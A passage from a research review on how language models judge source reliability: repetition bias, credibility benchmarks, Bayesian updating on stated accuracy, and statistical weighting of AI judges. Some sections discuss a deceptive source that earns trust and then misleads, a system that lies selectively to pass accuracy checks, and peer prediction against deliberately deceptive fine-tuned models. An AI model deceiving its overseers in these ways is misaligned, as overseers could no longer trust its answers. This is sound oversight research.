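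Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to answer as if the repeated table had appeared only once. They kept a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, and trained a second copy, the student, to minimise

0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition),

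where D measures how far apart the two copies' answer probabilities are. The first term preserves the original preferences, and the second removes the influence of the repeated table.

The training used newspapers and private people as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users. When a government agency's claim conflicted with one that had no source, the training and a prompt to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 79 per cent, from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The model kept about 73 per cent of its preference for the agency, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. The effect of repetition fell by a similar proportion, from 33.2 to 7.2 points, when the agency's claim conflicted with a social media user's. However, every repeated table in these tests was an exact copy. Copies on the internet are often paraphrases, which are harder to tell from independent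 reports, and Schuster and colleagues do not know whether the training and prompt would work on them.

### The SMeL Test

The web pages a model finds in a search are longer and messier than a table, and some are not meant to be factual. Ahdritz and Kleiman designed the SMeL Test (Synthetic Media Literacy Test) to resemble this situation. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of seven sources. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times* and Wikipedia served as reliable sources. The others were Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction website and rambling documents of unknown origin.

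The test has three tasks. Every prompt mixes the relevant documents with irrelevant web pages and instructs the model to ignore untrustworthy sources.

- *Ignoring dubious sources*: only an untrustworthy document answers the question, so the model should say that it doesn't know.
- *Resolving contradictions*: a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, and the model should give the reliable one.
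- *Active filtering*: the model writes a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, and should leave out the claim that appears only in the unreliable one.

The table shows how often models failed when the unreliable source was 4chan. The last two columns are averages over the three reliable sources.

| Model | Ignoring dubious sources | Resolving contradictions | Active filtering |
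|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 20.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 11.2% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 2.6% | 27.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 2.3% | 48.4% |

The last three models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were much better at resolving contradictions. But although o3 nearly always preferred a reliable source to 4chan, it still repeated 4chan's claim 99 per cent of the time when 4chan was the only source. Reddit was harder to filter out than 4chan. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on this task, included Reddit's claims in more than half of its summaries.

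The contrast in style between sources may have made the test easier than real searches, so Ahdritz and Kleiman also collected 413 pairs of real news articles on the same events, one from Reuters and one from an outlet that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable. They inserted a small contradiction into each pair, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. Llama 3.3 failed on 43 per cent of these pairs, up from 32 per cent on the generated documents, and GPT-4o failed on 29 per cent, up from 20 per cent. Choosing at random would fail on half of the pairs.

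### One claim from a named outlet

The SMeL Test uses a few sources of very different quality. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues instead used 132 real news outlets, 22 for each combination of high or low reliability and high, medium or low popularity. They took the reliability scores from the same combined expert ratings that Yang and Menczer used.

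The Learn2Discern benchmark compares a model's answers before and after it is shown a claim. The model first answers a numerical question, such as the ratio of pupils to teachers in a country in a given year. The next prompt gives a different figure from a named outlet and requests a new answer. The outlet's figure is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, regardless of how reliable the outlet is. The 4,248 questions include trivia, common-sense facts, web searches by real users, and statistics from the World Bank and a long-running survey of Americans.

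Ashkinaze and colleagues tested 13 models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the mini versions of the last three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x7B, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They ran nearly 670,000 trials, using five versions of the second prompt.

They measured source discernment as the rank correlation between how much a model changed its answer and the outlet's reliability. They also measured truth discernment, the correlation between that change and how much closer the outlet's figure was to the truth than the model's first answer. The last column of the table shows how often models kept a correct first answer when the outlet contradicted it.

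| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54% |

Source discernment was 0.03 overall and no higher than 0.06 for any model. The correlation with an outlet's popularity was higher but still small, at 0.07. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn popularity as a proxy for trustworthiness.

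From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, models became much better at recognising good claims and keeping correct answers, but no better at distinguishing outlets. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were slightly better at distinguishing outlets than their mini versions, but GPT-5 was no better than its mini version and worse than GPT-4o. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better general reasoning helps a model judge whether a claim is plausible, but judging an outlet requires specific knowledge that training may not supply.

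The user could be mistaken about what an outlet claimed, so a model might reasonably ignore the outlet. To test this, the researchers told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that they had searched the web and verified the outlet's statement, or showed them the statement as a search result. Neither version significantly changed the models' source discernment.

The correlations probably understate what the models can do. They pool questions with answers on very different scales, which adds a lot of noise, since a change of five is large for a percentage but tiny for a country's income. Models also began with the correct answer in about 36 per cent of trials, and they should then keep it whatever the outlet. Ashkinaze and colleagues also used a measure that avoids the problem of scale by comparing trials with the same question and the same multiplier. The more reliable outlet produced the larger change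 in only 51 or 52 per cent of these comparisons, counting ties as half, so source discernment was still close to chance.

GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and nobody appears to have published Learn2Discern scores for the leading models of late 2026. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026) tests whether a model will point out conflicting evidence without being asked, varying how credible the evidence is and how much is at stake.

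### A clear ranking with almost no discernment

In one study, 13 models ranked sources consistently, while in another, 13 models hardly distinguished them. Both results can be correct because the two studies measured different things.

Making a model choose between two tables can reveal a preference too small to matter when a source appears alone. Suppose a model moves its answer 60 per cent of the way towards a claim from a reliable outlet and 58 per cent of the way towards the same claim from an unreliable one. If it sees only one claim, its answer will be nearly the same whichever outlet the claim comes from. But if the two outlets contradict each other and the model accepts the claim from whichever outlet moves its answers more, it will choose the reliable one every time. The result for o3, which rejected 4chan only when it had a better alternative, fits this pattern.

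Schuster and colleagues' ranking was also consistent but not always strong. Gemma-3-4B preferred a government agency to a social media user by only 3.4 points, about a tenth of the effect of repeating that user's table. Averaging over thousands of prompts can reliably detect a preference this small, but someone using the model would rarely notice it.

The sources also differed. A label such as "Civil Registry" or a random username indicates the type of source, so a model can rank such sources using only a general stereotype. The sources in Learn2Discern were all news outlets, many of them obscure, so a model needed information about each one. The drop in performance on real news articles in the SMeL Test also suggests that models are worse at comparing sources of the same type.

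Neither result shows that models have learned how accurate sources are. The invented agencies and newspapers had no track record, so the first ranking reflects what models associate with each type of source. Ranking sources by type may be a sensible default, but it would favour a ministry over an amateur even when the amateur is more careful.

### Knowing which outlet is better and using it

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether models misjudge outlets or fail to use what they know about them. Their prompt asked the model to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 and then give its new answer, and told it to change its answer more for reliable outlets.

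The models' average ratings of the outlets correlated at 0.41 with the reference scores, similar to Yang and Menczer's 0.50. How much the models changed their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.09 with the reference scores. The ratings therefore matched the reference scores only partly, and the models' answers followed the ratings only partly, even when the models had just written them down.

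The 0.46 correlation may exaggerate how much the models' answers depend on what they learned about an outlet in training, because the models rated the outlet after seeing its claim. If the claim is implausible, a model may rate the outlet low and keep its own answer, which would produce a correlation even if the outlet never appeared in its training data. If reliability affected the answers only through the models' average assessment of each outlet, the correlation between the answers and the reference scores should be roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19. The observed correlation is half that, as one would expect if the ratings partly reflected the claims. Asking for the ratings in a separate conversation would remove this problem.

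Other experiments have also found that models can recognise unreliable information without acting on that judgment. Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered "I don't know" when a Reuters article contradicted an unreliable one. When asked to explain, it usually said that the Reuters article was more trustworthy, but it had not used this to choose an answer. While planning a summary, it also noted that a fan fiction page was not factual, but it gradually stopped taking this into account and included a grant programme that appeared only on that page. Pradhan and Goley's models gave weight to statistics that they could identify as impossible when reviewing them separately.

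A model's direct ratings of sources can even contradict the choices it makes between them. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with the models' earlier choices between tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the ratings favored the same source as the choices, but more strongly. In 38, the ratings significantly favored one source and the choices significantly favored the other. An overseer who relies only on ratings could therefore be wrong about which claims a model will accept.

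Some simple instructions help. Asking a model to rate the source's reliability first raised source discernment to 0.09, compared with 0.03 across all prompts. Telling it to check whether its first answer was correct made it better at keeping correct answers, and asking it to reason step by step improved two measures of how well it recognised accurate claims. Describing the task as Bayesian updating, with the source's reliability as the strength of the evidence, also improved source discernment. But this prompt made models change their answers too much in general, so they abandoned more correct answers and became worse at telling good claims from bad.

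## How models use a stated accuracy or a track record

In tests with real outlets, nobody knows exactly how accurate the *Daily Mail* is, or how accurate each model already estimates it to be. When models barely distinguish good outlets from bad ones, as in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, their estimates may be wrong or they may use them badly. An invented source removes both unknowns. The experimenter can state its accuracy or supply a record of its past answers, then calculate how much the source's claim should change the model's answer.

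### The correct response to a source of known accuracy

Suppose that a question has k options, and a source gives the right one with probability r. When it is wrong, it picks each of the other options equally often. If the source answers X, it had a probability r of doing so if X is right, and (1 − r)/(k − 1) if another option is right. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds of X by

r(k − 1) / (1 − r).

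This factor is the weight of a website's vote in Knowledge-Based Trust, without the logarithm. With four options, it is 27 for a source that is right 90 per cent of the time. It is 1 for a source that is right 25 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing, and 0 for a source that is never right, whose endorsement of X therefore rules X out. If a model gave X a 20 per cent chance, an endorsement from the 90 per cent source should raise this to 87 per cent.

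The formula assumes that the source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, generalise it by replacing 1/(k − 1) with the share of the source's errors that fall on X. If 80 per cent of the 90 per cent source's errors are one popular misconception, then when the source gives that answer, the odds that it is correct are multiplied by only about 11. For an answer that makes up 5 per cent of the source's errors, the factor is 180.

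### Dogs, professors and sources that are never right

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) compared three small reasoning models with this standard. They gave each model 800 four-option exam questions and added a hint that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a particular option was the answer. They sampled 200 to 500 answers per question, with and without the hint, and measured how much the hint changed the odds that the model chose the suggested option.

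The dog's opinion typically multiplied the odds by 11 in Qwen 3.5-2B and by 8 in Gemma 4-E2B. By the formula, these factors would be right for a source that is correct 79 and 73 per cent of the time, respectively. The professor's opinion multiplied the odds by 47 in Qwen and 31 in Gemma, which fits accuracies of 94 and 91 per cent. Both models sensibly gave the professor's opinion more weight than the dog's, but they gave the dog's far too much.

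Guo and colleagues also tried an "independent predictor" with a stated accuracy, because a user who mentions a dog's opinion may be hinting at their own. They told the models that the predictor, when wrong, was equally likely to choose any of the three incorrect options, as the formula assumes. The table converts their results into typical factors, based on 200 questions for each model.

| Stated accuracy | Correct factor | Qwen 3.5-2B | Gemma 4-E2B |
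|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 3 | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 9 | 27.1 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 57 | 54.0 | 6.8 |
| 100% | unlimited | 81.9 | 8.2 |

When the stated accuracy was 95 per cent, Qwen relied on the predictor nearly as much as it should have, but its reliance fell far too slowly as the stated accuracy dropped. When the prompt said that the predictor was never right, Qwen still chose the predictor's answer 79 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent when it had no hint. Gemma treated every predictor as if it were right 60 to 73 per cent of the time.

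The models moved away from an option when the prompt rejected it directly. When the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was *not* X, the odds of X fell by a factor of 22 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma. But the models did not infer from a source's record of failure that its answer was probably wrong. Even attributing an answer to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" slightly raised its odds. In one case, Gemma's written reasoning treated the malicious suggestion as an instruction to obey, which suggests that the models partly read a hint as a request rather than as evidence.

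Training could produce this habit. Guo and colleagues built a tiny network that responded correctly to an informative source and ignored an uninformative one, then rewarded it equally for following either. After this training, the uninformative source also influenced the network substantially. Developers may accidentally do something similar when they reward agreement with users, but the experiment does not show that this happened to Qwen or Gemma.

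A correct response also depends on what the model believed before the hint. The formula multiplies the model's original odds, so a suggestion that it considers absurd should remain unlikely after a modest endorsement. Kawada and Kellis tested this by fitting

log(final odds) = w × log(original odds) + effect of the suggestion,

where w is 1 for a model that follows Bayes' rule. On arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models they measured. With a w of 0.5, a model that considers an answer 100 times less likely than its rival acts as if it were only 10 times less likely. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found values between 0.9 and 1.1. They let their models reason before answering, whereas Kawada and Kellis measured the probability of an immediate answer, and this may explain the difference. The tasks and models also differed.

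### Larger models and wrong suggestions

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) tested larger models on 5,000 exam questions in English and four Indian languages. The models had to answer without written reasoning. Each hint attributed one wrong option to a source, such as a subject expert or "a source that is correct 90% of the time". The table shows how often models switched to the suggested wrong answer on questions they had answered correctly without the hint.

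| Model | 20% accurate | 50% accurate | 90% accurate | Subject expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Gemma responded strongly to the stated accuracy, Claude responded less, and GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 hardly responded. Larger models may respond more, since the small Gemma model in the previous experiment barely responded, but Qwen3 is about as large as the Gemma model used here. In all four models, the word "expert" had more influence than a stated accuracy of 90 per cent.

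Switching to a wrong answer is not always a mistake, because the model is not told that the experimenters chose a wrong option. The questions had up to ten options, and with ten the correct factors are 2.25, 9 and 81. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 80 per cent and the suggested one 2 per cent should keep its answer if the source is right half of the time (a factor of 9), but switch if the source is right 90 per cent of the time (a factor of 81). Gemma and Claude rarely switched until the stated accuracy reached 90 per cent, which is roughly what one would expect.

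GPT-5.4's steadiness would be correct if it were almost certain of its answers. But it got only 46 per cent of the questions right without a hint, so it had little reason for that confidence. Qwen's behaviour is harder to defend, since it was as likely to follow a source that is usually wrong as one that is usually right. Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure the models' confidence, so nobody can calculate the ideal switching rate. They also varied the stated accuracy only for wrong suggestions, so a model that ignores every source looks better on this test than one that weighs them correctly.

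### "Someone said that"

Most claims come with no stated accuracy, only a phrase such as "someone said". Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how this phrase affects models' probability estimates. Models estimated the probability of a conclusion before and after reading one more sentence, which the prompt introduced with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but learning of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely.

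In all 15 combinations of model and settings, the estimates moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, the phrase "someone said that" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points, which is appropriate because a reader who is unsure of the speaker should change their estimate less.

However, the phrase also made some estimates move in the wrong direction more often. Doubt about a speaker should make an update smaller, and should reverse it only if the speaker is more likely to be wrong than right. Nothing in the prompt suggested this, so models may partly treat hearsay as a sign that the opposite is true. Jhang does not say how large the updates should have been, because the dataset records only their correct direction.

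### A record with known outcomes

An experimenter can also show the model a source's past answers and let it work out the accuracy. The third study in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* does this with two invented villagers who forecast the level of a river each week. Each prompt contained 20 weeks of their forecasts with the actual outcomes. One villager was right 18 times and the other 10. Six models then rated from 0 to 100 how likely a new claim was to be true when one of the villagers endorsed it. The table shows how much higher the rating was when the better forecaster endorsed the claim.

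| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

A rough standard for the river forecasts is that an observer who starts with no opinion about a source, and sees it give c correct answers out of n, should estimate its accuracy as (c + 1)/(n + 2). That gives 86 per cent for the better forecaster and 50 per cent for the other, so a model with no other information about the river should rate them about 36 points apart. Sonnet and Qwen came close to this. GPT-5's ratings differed by only about 19 points, but it also recalled the better forecaster as having 14.25 correct weeks on average instead of 18, which would justify a difference of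 that size. Its main error may therefore have been in reading the record rather than in applying it.

The other two columns show how far the forecasting record carried over to claims about natural and spiritual causes. For a recurring summer fever, a natural cause might be goat pens, and a spiritual one might be the spirits of a burial ground. Five models gave the better forecaster more credit on natural causes but hardly any more on spiritual ones. One possible reason is that the models rated spiritual claims near zero anyway, leaving little room for an endorsement to matter. In a version set in a village where spirits exist, the gap between natural and spiritual causes closed for Qwen but remained for the other four.

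The forecaster's explanation for its success also affected the models' answers. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, its advantage on natural causes fell by about 5 to 18 points, although its record was identical. These models treated reliability as specific to a topic, which a single score per source cannot represent. But the study cannot show whether they generalised by the right amount, because no correct figure exists for how much skill at forecasting the river should count in a dispute about goats.

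### How firmly a model holds an estimate

A track record shows how many answers a source's accuracy is based on, which affects how much new errors should change the estimate. Suppose one source has been right 9 times out of 10 and another 90 times out of 100. Their estimated accuracies are similar, at 83 and 89 per cent. If each source then gives five wrong answers in a row, the first estimate should fall to 59 per cent and the second only to 85 per cent.

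Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether models keep track of this difference, using coin tosses instead of a source's answers. They showed nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion weights, either a sequence of tosses or the totals of heads and tails. They then added new tosses and used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. For 64 old tosses, the correct figure is 64.

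The figure ranged from 20 to 53 when the models saw the sequence, and from 9 to 151 when they saw the summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. But when a model first wrote down the counts in its reasoning, the figure was between 58 and 67 for both forms. Li and colleagues conclude that the models store an answer without the evidence behind it, and have to reread the text to work out how much weight that evidence carries. If source records work the same way, a model could stop trusting a source with a long good record after a few mistakes, or trust one with a short record for too long. Asking the model to tally the record first would be an easy precaution.

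### A record without an answer key

The prompt in the village example included what the river had actually done, but an overseer may not know the actual outcomes. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models without this information. The prompts showed five past questions and the answers that several other AI systems, called peers, had given, but not which answers were right. The model then saw the peers' answers to a new question and had to answer it.

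The first experiments used small models and two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. Training rewarded correct final answers. The test then swapped the peers' roles on the new question only, so the peer with the perfect record was now wrong. A model relying on the record should have followed that peer and done much worse. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell only from 73 to 62 per cent, and in some other tests accuracy rose. When both peers gave wrong answers, Qwen's accuracy fell to 5 per cent. The models depended heavily on the peers' current answers but made little use of their past ones.

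Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first saw only the record and wrote an assessment of each peer. It then received the new question with this assessment, but without the record. In the harder version, one of four peers was always right, and the other three gave wrong answers with convincing arguments. The table shows results on 90 general-knowledge questions when the model saw only the peers' final answers.

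| Model | Alone | With assessments | With assessments, after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 96.7% | 46.7% |

Separating the steps made the models use the peer's record, but it also led Gemini and DeepSeek to follow the formerly reliable peer on many questions they could have answered correctly alone. GPT-5-mini gained less from good advice but lost almost nothing to bad advice. A deceptive source could exploit models that behave like Gemini and DeepSeek by giving honest answers until they trust it, then misleading them. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026), a study of 40 open models in the deception game Werewolf, warns of this kind of attack.

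The models had no answer key, so they must have judged the peers in some other way. They could have looked at which peers agreed with each other, as the Dawid–Skene model does, or worked out the past answers themselves. The design suggests that they worked out the answers. In a sample record that Zhou and colleagues print, the four peers give four different answers to each of the five questions, so agreement can't show which peer is reliable. If the three wrong peers did sometimes agree, agreement would favour them over the honest peer.

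Accuracy varied with question difficulty, as would be expected if the models were using their own knowledge to mark the answers. Qwen3-4B identified the reliable peer 97 per cent of the time on general-knowledge questions, but only 53 per cent of the time on graduate-level science questions, where guessing would give 25 per cent. GPT-5-mini, which can answer more of the science questions, identified the reliable peer on them 90 per cent of the time.

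An overseer could use this ability to test AI systems on questions the overseer can answer, then trust the most accurate systems on questions it can't. This works only if accuracy on the easy questions predicts accuracy on the hard ones, which it wouldn't for a system that lies selectively.

### Truth discovery inside the prompt

A stricter test would give the model only conflicting answers to questions it cannot solve, and ask it to infer both the correct answers and each source's reliability from the pattern of agreement. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. Pradhan and Goley varied how many of three colleagues supported an analyst, but each conversation contained a single dispute and no history. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) estimates how reliable a model's advisers are, but it learns from verified answers and stores its estimates in a statistical model outside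 the language model. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) relies on agreement alone, but a separate expectation-maximization (EM) program makes the estimates.

A researcher could easily run the experiment by writing 1,000 yes/no questions about an invented town, so that no model could know the answers. Half the correct answers would be "yes". Three sources would answer the questions independently, with accuracies of 95, 70 and 65 per cent. The prompt would contain all 3,000 of their answers but no information about which sources were right. The most accurate source would agree with the second on 68 per cent of the questions and with the third on 63.5 per cent, while the second and third would agree with each other on only 56 per cent.

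The researcher would then ask the model new questions on which the two weaker sources contradict the best one. Majority voting would select the pair's answer, but the best source has an 81 per cent chance of being right. As a control, the researcher could shuffle the sources' names within each old question. This would preserve each question's split of votes but remove the differences in how often the sources agree, so any preference for the best source should disappear.

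Existing results suggest a model would struggle to do this without written reasoning. It would have to compare thousands of answers, and the models in the coin experiment could not properly weigh even 64 tosses until they had written down the counts. A model that can run code could program the EM algorithm and might do very well. Doing so would show that it knows the method and recognised when to use it, but not that it weighs sources this way whenever it reads conflicting documents. The researcher should therefore run the test with and without tools, and should not mention reliability in the instructions.

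## Estimating the reliability of AI systems from their agreements

An overseer can treat several AI systems as sources and use a separate program, rather than a language model, to weigh their answers. This goes wrong when the systems make the same mistakes, and recent studies have measured how often they do.

### From answers to warnings

Suppose a hospital wants to know which of an AI system's answers to distrust. It puts the same 1,000 questions to that system and to four others. If the answers are free text, software first groups those with the same meaning, so that "a day" and "24 hours" count as the same answer. EM then estimates each system's error table from the pattern of agreement, as Dawid and Skene did for doctors. The hospital uses these tables to weight the systems' votes, then sends an expert the answers that the weighted consensus rejects and those on questions where the consensus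 is uncertain.

AI systems' answers can be combined by weighting each system's vote according to its accuracy, as Knowledge-Based Trust does for websites. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no other way of combining the answers is more accurate, provided that the accuracies are correct and the errors are independent. With accuracies estimated from agreement alone, the weighted vote beat majority voting on exam questions, comparisons of chatbot answers and a maternal health dataset. But one very accurate system can outweigh all the others. On yes/no questions, for example, three systems that are each right 70 per cent of the time can outvote a fourth only if its accuracy is below about 93 per cent.

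To rank answers by risk, the hospital needs a measure of uncertainty. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the entropy of the Dawid–Skene probability. For a yes/no answer that is correct with probability q, this is

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when both answers are equally likely. A simpler score puts the share of votes in place of q, but it cannot tell one two-to-one split from another. In the earlier example with three sources, it gives every such split 0.92. The Dawid–Skene score is 0.33 when the weakest source dissents and 1.00 when the strongest does. If the whole panel agrees, the simpler score is zero whether the panel is right or wrong.

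A plain vote also ignores how confident each system is. In *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs*, Peiran Yao and colleagues replaced the votes with the probability each system gives to each answer. Their model learns how accurate each system is and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. It also counts answers with related meanings as support for each other. On three sets of open-ended questions, it was better than existing methods at finding true answers and at declining to answer when the candidates were false.

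Other methods handle tasks where AI judges compare two answers. The usual model gives each chatbot a quality score, and the log-odds that a judge prefers one chatbot's answer equal the difference between the two scores. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, added a number for each judge that represents how sharply it distinguishes good answers from bad ones. They estimated these numbers and the quality scores together, without labels. Their rankings matched human preferences better than rankings that treat all judges equally. They also warn that if the model of the judges is wrong, more data can increase confidence in a wrong ranking.

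### A panel of nine judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how much a panel of AI judges gains from such methods. The nine judges came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On AlphaNLI they chose the better of two explanations, and on RewardBench the better of two chatbot answers. For the first three datasets, the study treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

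| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Dawid–Skene improved results by less than a point on one dataset and made them slightly worse on two. An overseer without labels could not have picked the best judge instead, because identifying it requires labels. The last row shows what nine judges with the same error rates would have achieved by voting independently.

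Kohli converts the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of effective votes,

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation. On MNLI φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/φ, or 2.6. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the figure to 1.9.

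The judges agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of those, an error rate of 9 per cent. If they had erred independently, the rate would have been about 0.02 per cent. Disagreement was still a useful but weak sign of error. An expert who checked all 681 disputed items would find 251 of the panel's 280 errors, compared with about 191 in 681 items chosen at random.

Kohli included many sentence pairs that people disagree about, so some of the judges' apparent errors are debatable. But even on pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

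### Retrieval systems that cross-check their sources

The same statistics can be used to rate the websites an AI system reads. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant ones in the model's prompt, usually without considering who wrote them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system called RA-RAG that first estimates how reliable each source is.

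RA-RAG estimates the reliability of sources from their answers to a set of test questions. A language model answers each question separately from each source's documents, and a filter replaces answers that the documents don't support with "I don't know". At first every source has the same weight, and the most common answer counts as true. The system then scores each source by the share of its answers that match the consensus, excluding "I don't know" answers. With N sources, a source with score *w* gets the weight N*w* − 1. The system recomputes the consensus with these weights and repeats the process until the weights converge. To answer a user, it checks the sources in order, starting with the most reliable, and stops once it has found four with relevant information.

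Hwang and colleagues created artificial sources for three sets of trivia and search questions. RA-RAG beat majority voting and ordinary retrieval, and came close to a version that knew each source's true reliability. In a harder test, some of the nine sources were right 90 per cent of the time and the rest 10 per cent. Majority voting got much worse once the unreliable sources outnumbered the reliable ones, while RA-RAG declined much less. RA-RAG can still fail against a hostile majority, because its first round is a plain vote. If five of the nine sources always gave the same false answers, they would win that round and receive the highest reliability scores.

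When RA-RAG consulted only four of 1,000 sources, it processed 99 per cent less text than when it consulted them all, and the share of questions it answered correctly fell only from 78.0 to 76.8 per cent.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a social media account that posts breaking news. They turned each claim into a yes/no question and checked it against 20 results from Google News.

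| Source | Estimated reliability | Share of claims that were true |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| News account | 66.0% | 73.8% |

The estimates ranked the three sources correctly. However, the politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so the search results may have included reports of its verdicts. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics remain difficult because there are few other sources to compare.

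### Peer prediction

The methods described so far take the answers as given. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, tries to give respondents an incentive to answer honestly. It scores each respondent by how much their answer helps to predict another respondent's.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, by Tianyi Alex Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen, applies this to language models. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer A_t, both before and after reading another participant's answer A_s. The second participant's score is

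log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t),

averaged over all the other answers and experts. If reading A_s raises the probability from 25 to 60 per cent, the score is 1.26 bits. If a misleading answer lowers it to 10 per cent, the score is −1.32 bits.

Under certain assumptions, no participant can gain by lying while all the others are honest, and no other stable combination of strategies gives a higher reward. The main assumption is that all participants and experts agree on how likely each combination of answers is. Qiu and colleagues prove that an approximate version of the result holds when they disagree about these probabilities, if there are enough participants and experts and their views are drawn from the same population. Participants would earn the same reward if they all swapped "yes" and "no" and the experts knew it, because their answers would predict each other just as accurately. The Dawid–Skene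 model has the same ambiguity.

Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert used for scoring was an off-the-shelf model with 135 million weights, about 60 times smaller than Llama. Scoring answers this way worked better than asking a model with 7 billion weights to judge them directly.

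Smaller experts were also better than larger ones at telling honest models from deceptive ones. Direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely on the other answers, so honest answers help it more and misleading ones hurt it more. With a larger expert of 7 billion parameters, peer prediction scores had a correlation of −0.16 with whether answers were correct, compared with 0.24 for a direct judge of the same size, so direct judging is better when the overseer has a capable judge.

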